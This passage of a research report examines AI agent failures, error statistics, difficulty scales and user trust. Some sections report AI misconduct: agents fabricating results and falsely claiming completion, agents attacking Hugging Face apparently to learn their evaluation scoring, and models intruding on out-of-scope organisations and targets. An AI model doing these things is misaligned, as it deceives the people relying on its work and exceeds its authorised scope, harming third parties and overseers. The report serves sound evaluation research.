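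This kind of failure develops as the agent's record of its work grows, so a single question cannot reproduce it. The software has to compress the record to keep going, which can remove instructions. A software fault made the problem worse here by restarting the agents 14 times in one project and five times in the other, losing some information each time. Kirgis and colleagues doubt that the fault affected the results much, since both projects failed in similar ways.

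#### Missing context

Trick questions also leave out information, but people can supply it from general knowledge. At work, the missing information is often specific to the employer, such as which of two spreadsheets is current. Patwardhan and colleagues shortened their task descriptions to 42% of the original length by leaving out details such as where to find data in the files, and GPT-5 did worse on the shorter versions. A professional new to the company might also have done worse, but the researchers did not test this.

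#### False claims of completion

Patwardhan and colleagues report that Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 often promised files but did not deliver them. In one run that Roig read, Maverick couldn't get its program to work, so it made up figures (100 customers with an average age of 35.5) and saved them as its answer. This kind of failure is rarely possible in simple tests, because the model only has to produce an answer.

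In the research projects, the main agent delegated some work to other agents, which invented or misreported results five times. The main agent was instructed to check their work and caught all five errors.

### How large is each group?

The field data come mostly from software, where agents submit *pull requests*, proposed changes that a project's maintainers can accept (merge) or reject. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues, 2026) covers 33,596 pull requests by five coding agents, 71% of which were merged. The researchers also looked for the main reason behind each of 600 rejections, 562 of which were still accessible.

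| Reason for rejection | Pull requests | Share of 562 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody meaningfully reviewed it | 228 | 41% |
| It duplicated other work | 142 | 25% |
| It failed automated checks | 99 | 18% |
| The change was incorrect or incomplete | 34 | 6% |
| The project did not want the feature | 24 | 4% |
| The agent misread instructions, misunderstood the task or chose the wrong branch | 18 | 3% |
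| Other | 17 | 3% |

Only the 18 cases of misreading, misunderstanding or choosing the wrong branch clearly resemble failures on simple tests. They make up 3% of the rejected pull requests, or 9% if we exclude those that nobody reviewed or that duplicated other work. The true share could be higher, because an elementary slip can also make an agent fail an automated check.

The share was much larger in the other two studies that allow a count. It was 39% in Sharifloo and colleagues' programming tasks, if that includes every task that models mistook for another type of problem. In Roig's study, it was at least 23% of failed runs. That figure includes only errors involving confused IDs, irrelevant tables, dropped punctuation, and counting or estimating by eye, for which he reports the number of runs affected. These differences partly reflect what the researchers studied. Sharifloo and colleagues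 kept only tasks that every model failed, Roig's tasks included deliberate distractions, and many of the rejected pull requests had nothing wrong with them.

For the same reason, a rejection rate does not measure errors alone. *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (2026), which examined pull requests from the same collection as Ehsani and colleagues, reports that maintainers rejected 46% of the fixes proposed by four agents, but the reasons include low priority as well as faulty code. Maintainers also merged 84% of documentation changes but only 55% of changes meant to improve performance, so an agent's overall merge rate depends on the work people give it.

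For some purposes, the severity of an error matters more than its type. Patwardhan and colleagues had other experts rate a sample of GPT-5's work that had lost to a professional's. They considered about half of it usable but weaker than the professional's, and in 23% of ratings they preferred GPT-5's version after all. About 29% of ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", including about 3% "catastrophic", meaning the work would be harmful or dangerously wrong if used. GPT-5 lost at most 61% of its comparisons, so at most about 18% of its deliverables were unfit for use and at most about 2% were catastrophic. The ratings don't show how many of the catastrophic errors were elementary.

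### Agents that exceed their authority

The most serious agent incidents of 2026 involved capable models acting outside their authorised scope. METR, an organisation that tests AI agents, reported in August that about 700 OpenAI agents had taken part in an attack on the AI platform Hugging Face during a security evaluation. The attack seemed aimed mainly at finding out how the evaluation would score the agents. According to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations. Reuters reported in September that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

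The Next Web reports that in simulations by the UK's AI Security Institute, a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra with its cyber safeguards off carried out an unrequested attack on out-of-scope targets in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The released version of Astra matches the human average on SimpleBench, so a high score on a simple test would have given little assurance against such behaviour. Two models are too few to establish a trend, but a more capable agent can do more harm when it ignores a limit, and it will often do better on simple tests as well.

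Asking a model whether it may enter a system without permission would probably not predict whether it would do so during a task. As with Wu and colleagues' impossible requests, a model may answer correctly and still act against its answer while working. ShellBench comes closer to measuring this behavior because it counts broken safety requirements during office tasks.

A more suitable simple test would give an agent an easy job with an obvious shortcut that its instructions forbid. Most people would know at once not to take the shortcut. Researchers could measure how often the agent takes it, and include a version that allows the shortcut to detect agents that refuse everything. The test would need tools and a realistic setting, so it would be simple only in that people find the right choice easy.

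#### When an elementary mistake is the danger

Elementary mistakes can also be dangerous, especially when an agent can act without approval. In one of the research projects, Kirgis and colleagues found that the agent had saved an access token, which works like a password, among the project's files, where anyone able to read them could have used it. The agent had no harmful aim and broke no technical barrier. A test in which the agent has to prepare files for sharing could have predicted the mistake, while simply asking it whether to publish a password might not have.

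In another case, Maverick was instructed to create folders in a particular place, but after looking up the location of the program it was running in, it started creating them there instead. Roig's tests ran in an isolated environment, so this did no damage, but an agent that made the same mistake while deleting folders could have destroyed the wrong ones. Substituting another company for the one missing from the database, a mistake that most people would avoid, could also have caused harm if a manager had based a payment or a credit decision on the substitute's figures.

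These examples show how elementary mistakes could cause harm, but they come from tests and don't show how often such harm occurs. People may also have made an elementary mistake in the 2026 evaluations, since Anthropic described its own as misconfigured. If the models mistook real organisations for practice targets, testing whether they notice such mix-ups might have been informative, but it would not have covered agents that knew the limits and ignored them.

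### Failures that people catch or never notice

Human reviewers catch many errors before anyone records them as failures, so the recorded errors depend on the reviewers as well as the model. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end, the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as written by AI, and output per developer had roughly doubled. The share of changes that developers later reversed and the rate of later fixes both stayed flat.

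This is encouraging, because the company's customers use the software and would notice many serious faults. But reviewing also changed. Each reviewer handled about twice as many pull requests, automated review overtook human review, and more human reviewers approved changes without comment. The share of changes that a company reverses depends on three things:

share reversed = share with a serious error × share of those that pass review × share of the rest that someone later notices

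With invented values, the same result can hide quite different situations:

| Situation | Changes with a serious error | Errors that pass review | Remaining errors noticed later | Changes reversed | Changes with errors never noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 10% | 20% | 50% | 1% | 1% |
| Better code, weaker review | 5% | 40% | 50% | 1% | 1% |
| Same code, weaker review, less noticed | 10% | 40% | 25% | 1% | 3% |

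A flat reversal rate therefore cannot show whether the code improved or people noticed fewer of its faults. Even with a flat rate, doubling the number of changes would roughly double the number of reversals.

Review at other companies is uneven. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined pull requests from 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of the pull requests not attributed to AI, and the share was typically about eight percentage points lower for AI pull requests. The gap disappeared when the results were weighted by contributor. Among "fleet operators", presumably people who run many agents at once, the share fell below 30%, or to about 40% in repositories that stayed active throughout. The share for this group was already only about 50% in early 2024, so agents cannot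 fully explain the low rate of review.

Careful checking takes a lot of time, which gives companies a reason to do less of it. In Patwardhan and colleagues' study, an expert needed 109 minutes on average to assess a model's work, compared with 404 minutes to do the task. GPT-5 was 90 times as fast as a professional, but only 1.12 times as fast after including the time to check its work and redo what was unsatisfactory.

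The public record of incidents is even less complete. Companies decide what to disclose, and they may not discover a problem for some time. The evaluations in which Anthropic's models entered other organisations dated back to April, but the company disclosed them at the end of July. Nobody publishes the number of comparable tasks that agents completed without incident, so we cannot calculate an incident rate from the known cases.

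A company can estimate its own error rate by having experts recheck a random sample of finished work, including work that reviewers approved and nobody complained about. Errors in 20 of 1,000 items would give an estimate of 2%, plus or minus about 0.9 percentage points. If the experts also recorded each error's type and whether the model had enough information to avoid it, the company could see how many of the errors a simple test might have predicted.

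## Whether AI errors follow human difficulty, and what people infer from them

A person who fails an easy question usually fails harder ones in the same subject. A teacher who sees a pupil get 7 × 8 wrong will not expect the pupil to solve a quadratic equation. People who worry about simple AI failures often apply the same rule to models, but this assumes that AI errors follow human difficulty, which may not be true.

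Suppose half of the candidates for a job are strong and half are weak. Strong candidates get 99% of easy questions and 80% of hard ones right, and weak candidates get 70% and 10% right. A candidate picked at random has a 45% chance of answering a hard question correctly. If the candidate first fails an easy question, the chance drops to 12%, because weak candidates fail easy questions 30 times as often as strong ones. If the candidate instead first fails a different hard question, the chance drops only to 23%.

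Failing an easy question is more informative because strong candidates almost never do it. If strong and weak AI models failed easy questions equally often, such a failure would leave the estimate at 45%.

### Older models had no safe level of difficulty

Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) ran the best-known test of this assumption in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*. They gave 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families questions on addition, anagrams, geography and science, along with practical tasks such as rescheduling an agenda. They put all the questions on one difficulty scale, using people's estimates of how many others would fail.

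Models made more errors on questions that people considered harder, but they also made errors on easy ones. No LLaMA model reached 60% accuracy on the easiest questions, and the only nearly error-free results were GPT-4's on science questions up to medium difficulty. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 mainly on questions of medium or high difficulty, so failures on easy questions seem to be weak evidence of which of the two is stronger.

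The researchers also asked people to judge the models' answers. These people often accepted wrong answers, even on easy questions, and their checking was reliable only for easy additions and a range of anagrams. Newer models made this problem worse by declining fewer questions and giving more plausible wrong answers.

The study counted tasks as easy even if some people were expected to fail them. Participants expected 18% of others to fail to make a word from the letters "efe", and 35% to fail to add 24,427 and 7,120. The study excluded models that reason at length or use tools. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues later collected dozens of similar failures by newer models, including o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but they picked the examples by hand, so the collection can't show how common such failures are.

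### Reasoning models follow the human order loosely

*KCSAT-ML* (Park, Kim and Kim, 2026) tested more recent models on 339 mathematics questions from South Korea's university entrance exam. About half a million students take the exam each year, and the exam authority publishes the share who got each of these questions wrong. The students' error rate explained 27% of the variation in the models' average accuracy on each question when the models answered almost immediately, and 18% when they reasoned first. The 18% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.42 between the students' and models' error rates.

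Models varied widely around this average. In some pairs with almost the same accuracy, one model missed the questions that most students missed, while the other solved the hardest questions but failed easier ones. Extra reasoning sometimes contributed by leading a model away from a correct answer it had already reached.

These results provide little evidence about simple questions, because Park and colleagues counted a question as easy if up to half the students got it wrong, and the authority publishes no error rates for the exam's easiest questions. The best models also made few errors. Gemini 3 Pro scored 99.4%, missing two questions out of 339, which is too few to show any pattern, and GPT-5.1 missed 23.

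Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, compared students with more than 20 models, including GPT-5, on 4,183 questions from medical, English and university admission exams. They estimated how hard each question was for the models with a standard formula from educational testing:

probability of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

One study used the answers of a whole group of models to calculate a single difficulty value for each question, with a formula that gives a model a 50% chance of answering correctly when its ability equals the question's difficulty. The researchers compared these values with how difficult the questions were for students. They also asked the models to predict how hard students would find each question. These predictions had an average rank correlation of only 0.28 with the students' results, and the difficulty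 values calculated from the models' own errors matched those results even less well.

The match is probably weak partly because many questions that were hard for students were trivial for the models, so the models' results varied too little to show a strong correlation. The models were also barely better than chance at predicting which questions they would get wrong, so users can't rely on asking a model whether it can do a task.

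#### Evidence from other tasks

A similar mismatch appears in marking pupils' short answers, a task closer to real work. *Autoscoring Anticlimax*, a 2026 meta-analysis, found that human difficulty did not explain which items were hard for models. But it measured human difficulty by how much human markers disagreed, and markers can disagree because the marking instructions are vague.

*Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models solving word puzzles missed words that people found easily, such as "data" and "papa", more than 92% of the time. Difficulty was more similar between models than between any model and people. The study compared models with one another by puzzle but with people by word, so the two levels of similarity are not strictly comparable.

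*Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) provides some evidence on the other side. It tested 142 people and 46 models on everyday reasoning about cause and effect and found similar patterns of error, with small changes in wording often misleading both. But people averaged only 71%, so many of the questions were not easy for them. The result makes it less likely that models reason in a way entirely unlike people, but it doesn't show that they are reliable on questions nearly everyone gets right.

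Even the leading models of November 2026 regularly failed a few families of questions on Humanity's First Exam. How hard people find questions is therefore a rough guide to current models' average error rate, but models can still fail easy ones. A model's failure on an easy question is also much weaker evidence that it will fail a hard one than the same failure by a person would be.

### Predicting errors from the demands of a task

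If one scale of difficulty works poorly, several may work better. *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2026), by some of the same researchers, takes this approach. Its method, ADeLe ("annotated demand levels"), rates what each question requires and compares that with what a model can do.

ADeLe has 18 scales, each from 0 to 5 or higher. They include logical reasoning, knowledge of several fields, identifying relevant information, and how unusual the question is. The researchers described each level, and GPT-4o used these descriptions to rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. On a sample of the questions, its ratings agreed well with the consensus of five people.

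Fifteen models then answered the questions. A model's ability on a scale is roughly the level at which it answers half the questions correctly. To reduce the effect of other demands, the calculation for each level uses only questions rated no higher than that level on every other scale.

A small version of DeepSeek R1, for example, had an ability of 4.5 in quantitative reasoning and 4.3 in logical reasoning. It got 90.5% on GSM8K, a test of school arithmetic whose typical question requires level 2 in quantitative reasoning and level 1 in logical reasoning. It scored only 13.3% on the hard version of OlymMATH, a set of competition problems that typically require about level 4 and sometimes level 5. Both tests supposedly measure mathematical reasoning, so a reader could not have predicted the difference from their names alone.

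#### How accurate the predictions are

The researchers trained a separate statistical model for each AI model to predict its success on single questions, using the demand ratings and the AI model's results on other questions. They measured the accuracy of these predictions with AUROC, the probability that a question the AI model got right receives a higher predicted chance of success than one it got wrong. Guessing gives 0.5, as does using the AI model's overall accuracy as the prediction, because that assigns every question the same chance.

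| Questions to predict | AUROC |
|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.84 |
| Questions from new tasks | 0.81 |
| Questions from new benchmarks | 0.75 |

ADeLe can therefore identify many likely failures in advance, but on a new benchmark it would put about one in four such pairs of questions in the wrong order. The 0.75 figure is more relevant to a buyer because a company's own tasks may differ from the training questions at least as much as a new benchmark does.

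ADeLe can also be used to study simple failures. If a question has low ratings on every scale, ADeLe should predict success, so a model that repeatedly fails it has a weakness the scales miss. Altered puzzles might be an exception, because the scale for unusual questions could detect them. Failures on the car-wash question may involve identifying relevant information, which ADeLe already covers. Reasoning models were clearly better at this than other models, which fits the finding that reasoning removes some simple failures.

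These results cover only text, so ADeLe cannot yet explain failures on perceptual tests. All 15 models date from early 2025 or before, and few questions were hard enough for the top level. The researchers would have to repeat the work with current models and agents to show that ADeLe predicts errors in the jobs people give them now.

#### The case against a single score

In an essay urging others to adopt the method, the ADeLe Team criticises both single-score indices, such as Epoch AI's, and analyses that look for underlying factors in models' scores. Such analyses detect only abilities on which the models differ, so a weakness shared by every model of a generation doesn't appear as a factor.

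The team has an interest in promoting its own method, but the statistical point holds. It is also why claim (b) can be true even if scores on simple tests don't correlate with errors at work across models.

A 2026 extension of Epoch's index keeps the statistical approach but uses four skill axes instead of one. It scores groups of people, from average adults to committees of experts, alongside the models. Most people score almost perfectly on abstract puzzles and on VPCT, the test about rolling balls, but close to chance on graduate-level science questions. Many models show the opposite pattern, so no single score can rank people and models correctly on both kinds of test.

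In the extended index, each test has its own weight for each skill. The four skills correspond roughly to abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, work as an agent, and older question-and-answer tests. A test-taker's expected score starts at the score for guessing and rises along an S-shaped curve as the weighted total of the test-taker's skills increases relative to the test's difficulty. Strength in one skill can make up for weakness in another.

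VPCT falls mainly on the puzzle axis, while the Remote Labor Index, which is based on freelance projects, falls mainly on the agent axis. Weakness on VPCT therefore does not directly measure weakness on freelance projects, although skills on different axes can still be correlated. The best models score above every human group in scientific knowledge but still below experts on abstract puzzles.

The result supports using more than one score, but it is weak evidence for these four particular skills. Only 6% of the possible pairings of test-taker and test have a score, about six per test-taker. Without extra assumptions, such as that experts are at least as good as average adults at everything, repeated calculations produced different axes. Even with the assumptions, four of ten calculations placed the human groups differently.

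### What people infer from one answer

Few users have a profile of a model's abilities. They ask a few questions, look at the answers, and decide what else to use the model for. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, describe this step as the *human generalization function*, written

*b*(*x* | *x*′, *f*)

People use a model's answer to one question to judge how likely it is to answer a different question correctly. Someone who sees a model solve a physics problem may become more confident that it can do arithmetic, but not that it knows Japanese literature.

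A model that is better on paper can do worse in use if people generalise wrongly. Vafa and colleagues give an example with two models:

| Type of question | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Right | Right |
| Calculus with one variable | Wrong | Wrong |
| Calculus with several variables | Wrong | Right |

Suppose model A can do only arithmetic, while model B can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. A user who recognizes A's limit and uses it only for arithmetic will always get right answers. If the same user sees B solve multivariable problems, they may assume it can also solve the easier single-variable ones. If they then use B equally for all three types of problem, a third of its answers will be wrong, even though B can do everything A can and more.

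Vafa and colleagues collected 18,972 examples of how people generalise from one answer to another, using questions from 79 tasks ranging from law and business to logic puzzles. Each participant estimated the chance that a language model would answer a question correctly, saw an answer to another question, and could then revise the estimate. With randomly chosen pairs of questions, most people did not change their estimates. The researchers therefore selected pairs that were more likely to change people's minds, so people revised their estimates more often in the full collection than they would with random pairs.

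The changes were regular enough for a language model to predict. Vafa and colleagues used these predictions to estimate how well various models would do on the questions people would choose to give them. Larger models did better when mistakes had minor consequences, but when the consequences were serious, more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse than less capable ones, because a few good answers made people overconfident.

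The harm a wrong answer does determines how confident a user needs to be. If a wrong answer does nine times as much harm as a right answer does good, using the model is worthwhile only when it is right more than 90% of the time. A user who believes the model is 95% accurate will use it, but if it is really 80% accurate, ten answers bring eight units of benefit and 18 of harm. If a wrong answer did only as much harm as a right answer does good, the user would still be better off using the model despite the same mistaken belief.

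Participants in this study judged hypothetical models from single answers and delegated no work. Real users can learn from experience, and the models of 2026 have different strengths. The result is therefore better evidence for the mechanism than for any claim about which current models people trust too much.

### How a surprising error changes trust and use

Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, directly tested whether people apply to AI the rule about easy and hard questions that they apply to humans. They used 414 school mathematics questions, on which ChatGPT 3.5 scored 82% and people averaged 67%. ChatGPT's errors were unrelated to how hard people found the questions, so a failure on an easy question was no more informative than a failure on a hard one.

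Participants expected ChatGPT to do worse on questions that were harder for people, even though its performance did not follow that pattern. For each ten points of extra difficulty, their estimate of its chance of success fell by about three points, compared with six or seven when they were predicting another person. They also lowered their estimates more after seeing it fail an easy question, and raised them more after seeing it solve a hard one.

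#### Using AI for everything or nothing

A second experiment tested whether experience corrects the mistake. Participants decided 60 times whether to give a mathematics question to a person or an AI, and saw the result each time. People were better at one type of question and the AI at the other. Participants then chose who would answer a final set of questions of both types.

| Final choice | Success on easy questions | Success on hard questions | Average |
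|---|---|---|---|
| AI for both types | 66% | 66% | 66% |
| People for easy questions, AI for hard ones | 78% | 66% | 72% |
| People for both types | 78% | 23% | 50.5% |

When the AI had a name and appeared to type its answers, 34% of participants chose it for both easy and hard questions, although people were better than the AI at the easy ones. When the researchers presented it as a neutral "black box", 15% did so, and the share making the best choice rose from 55% to 73%. Each group had fewer than 60 people, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Given the success rates, rejecting the AI altogether would have lost far more correct answers than using it for everything.

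#### Equally useless answers

Dreyfuss and Raux ran a field experiment with 905 current or expectant parents, using real conversations with Dewey, a parenting-advice chatbot. They paired answers that parents had rated equally useless but not equally reasonable. For example, if someone asks which car seat to buy, advice on where to install the seat is as useless as a baby food recommendation, but more reasonable because it is at least about car seats.

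The less reasonable errors reduced trust 75% more than the more reasonable ones. Afterwards, 39% of the people who had seen the less reasonable errors chose a link to the chatbot, Dewey, over parenting articles, compared with 49% of those who had seen the more reasonable ones. Only 1.3% and 3.3% went on to use it, but these percentages represent only about 6 and 15 people. Parents rated a large majority of Dewey's answers as highly useful, so some of the people who chose the articles probably missed a helpful source because of an unrepresentative mistake.

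#### A study that found no clear effect

Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, did not find the same reaction, though they had expected to. Their 577 participants watched an AI tool draw ten diagrams and make one, three or five errors, on either the simplest or the most complex diagrams. They then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, earning $0.50 for each success.

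The average bid fell from $0.27 after one error to $0.21 after five, so people responded to the error rate. Bids averaged $0.23 after errors on easy diagrams and $0.25 after errors on hard ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. The true difference could still be as large as about three cents, roughly the effect of seeing two more errors. Participants' general expectations of AI also fell more after errors on easy diagrams, so the study doesn't rule out an effect on trust.

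The field and laboratory results may differ because some of the errors looked odder than others. A faulty three-part diagram is a mistake on an easy task, but it is less strange than recommending baby food to someone who asked about car seats. Anthis and colleagues suggest that people may accept an unusual pattern of strengths if it is clear enough to learn. Calculators, for example, are very good at arithmetic and cannot hold a conversation, yet people find them easy to use.

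### Harm from a failure that predicts little

A model's failure on an easy task can cause harm by changing what people use the model for, even if it is a poor predictor of errors at work. Suppose, using invented rates, that an assistant misfiles 2% of customer requests and staff misfile 5%. If a manager sees the assistant fail the car-wash question and withdraws it, there will be 30 more errors per 1,000 requests. Another manager sees the same assistant solve a difficult mathematics problem and has it count stock in photographs. If it gets 20% of counts wrong and staff get 5% wrong, that adds 150 errors per 1,000 counts. In both cases the harm comes from the manager's inference, and better information about the actual task would prevent it.

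Widely shared failures are especially likely to mislead in this way, because people share them for being absurd. Training a model to answer the famous trick questions can also mislead users, who may trust it more even if its error rate on real work hasn't changed.

Raux suggests in an interview (Zaino, 2025, *New Research Highlights the Psychology, Policy of AI and Algorithms*) that developers could give more weight in training to the mistakes that damage trust most. This might stop people from abandoning useful tools over a strange error. But it could also remove the strange errors that alert users to a problem, leaving only errors that look reasonable. In the 2024 study by Zhou and colleagues, people accepted many plausible wrong answers.

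A company can measure misplaced trust separately from the model's error rate. It could show employees a sample of the model's answers, ask them to predict how often the model will succeed at each of their usual tasks, and compare their predictions with checked results. Tasks where employees overestimate the model need more review, and tasks where they underestimate it may be safe to delegate.
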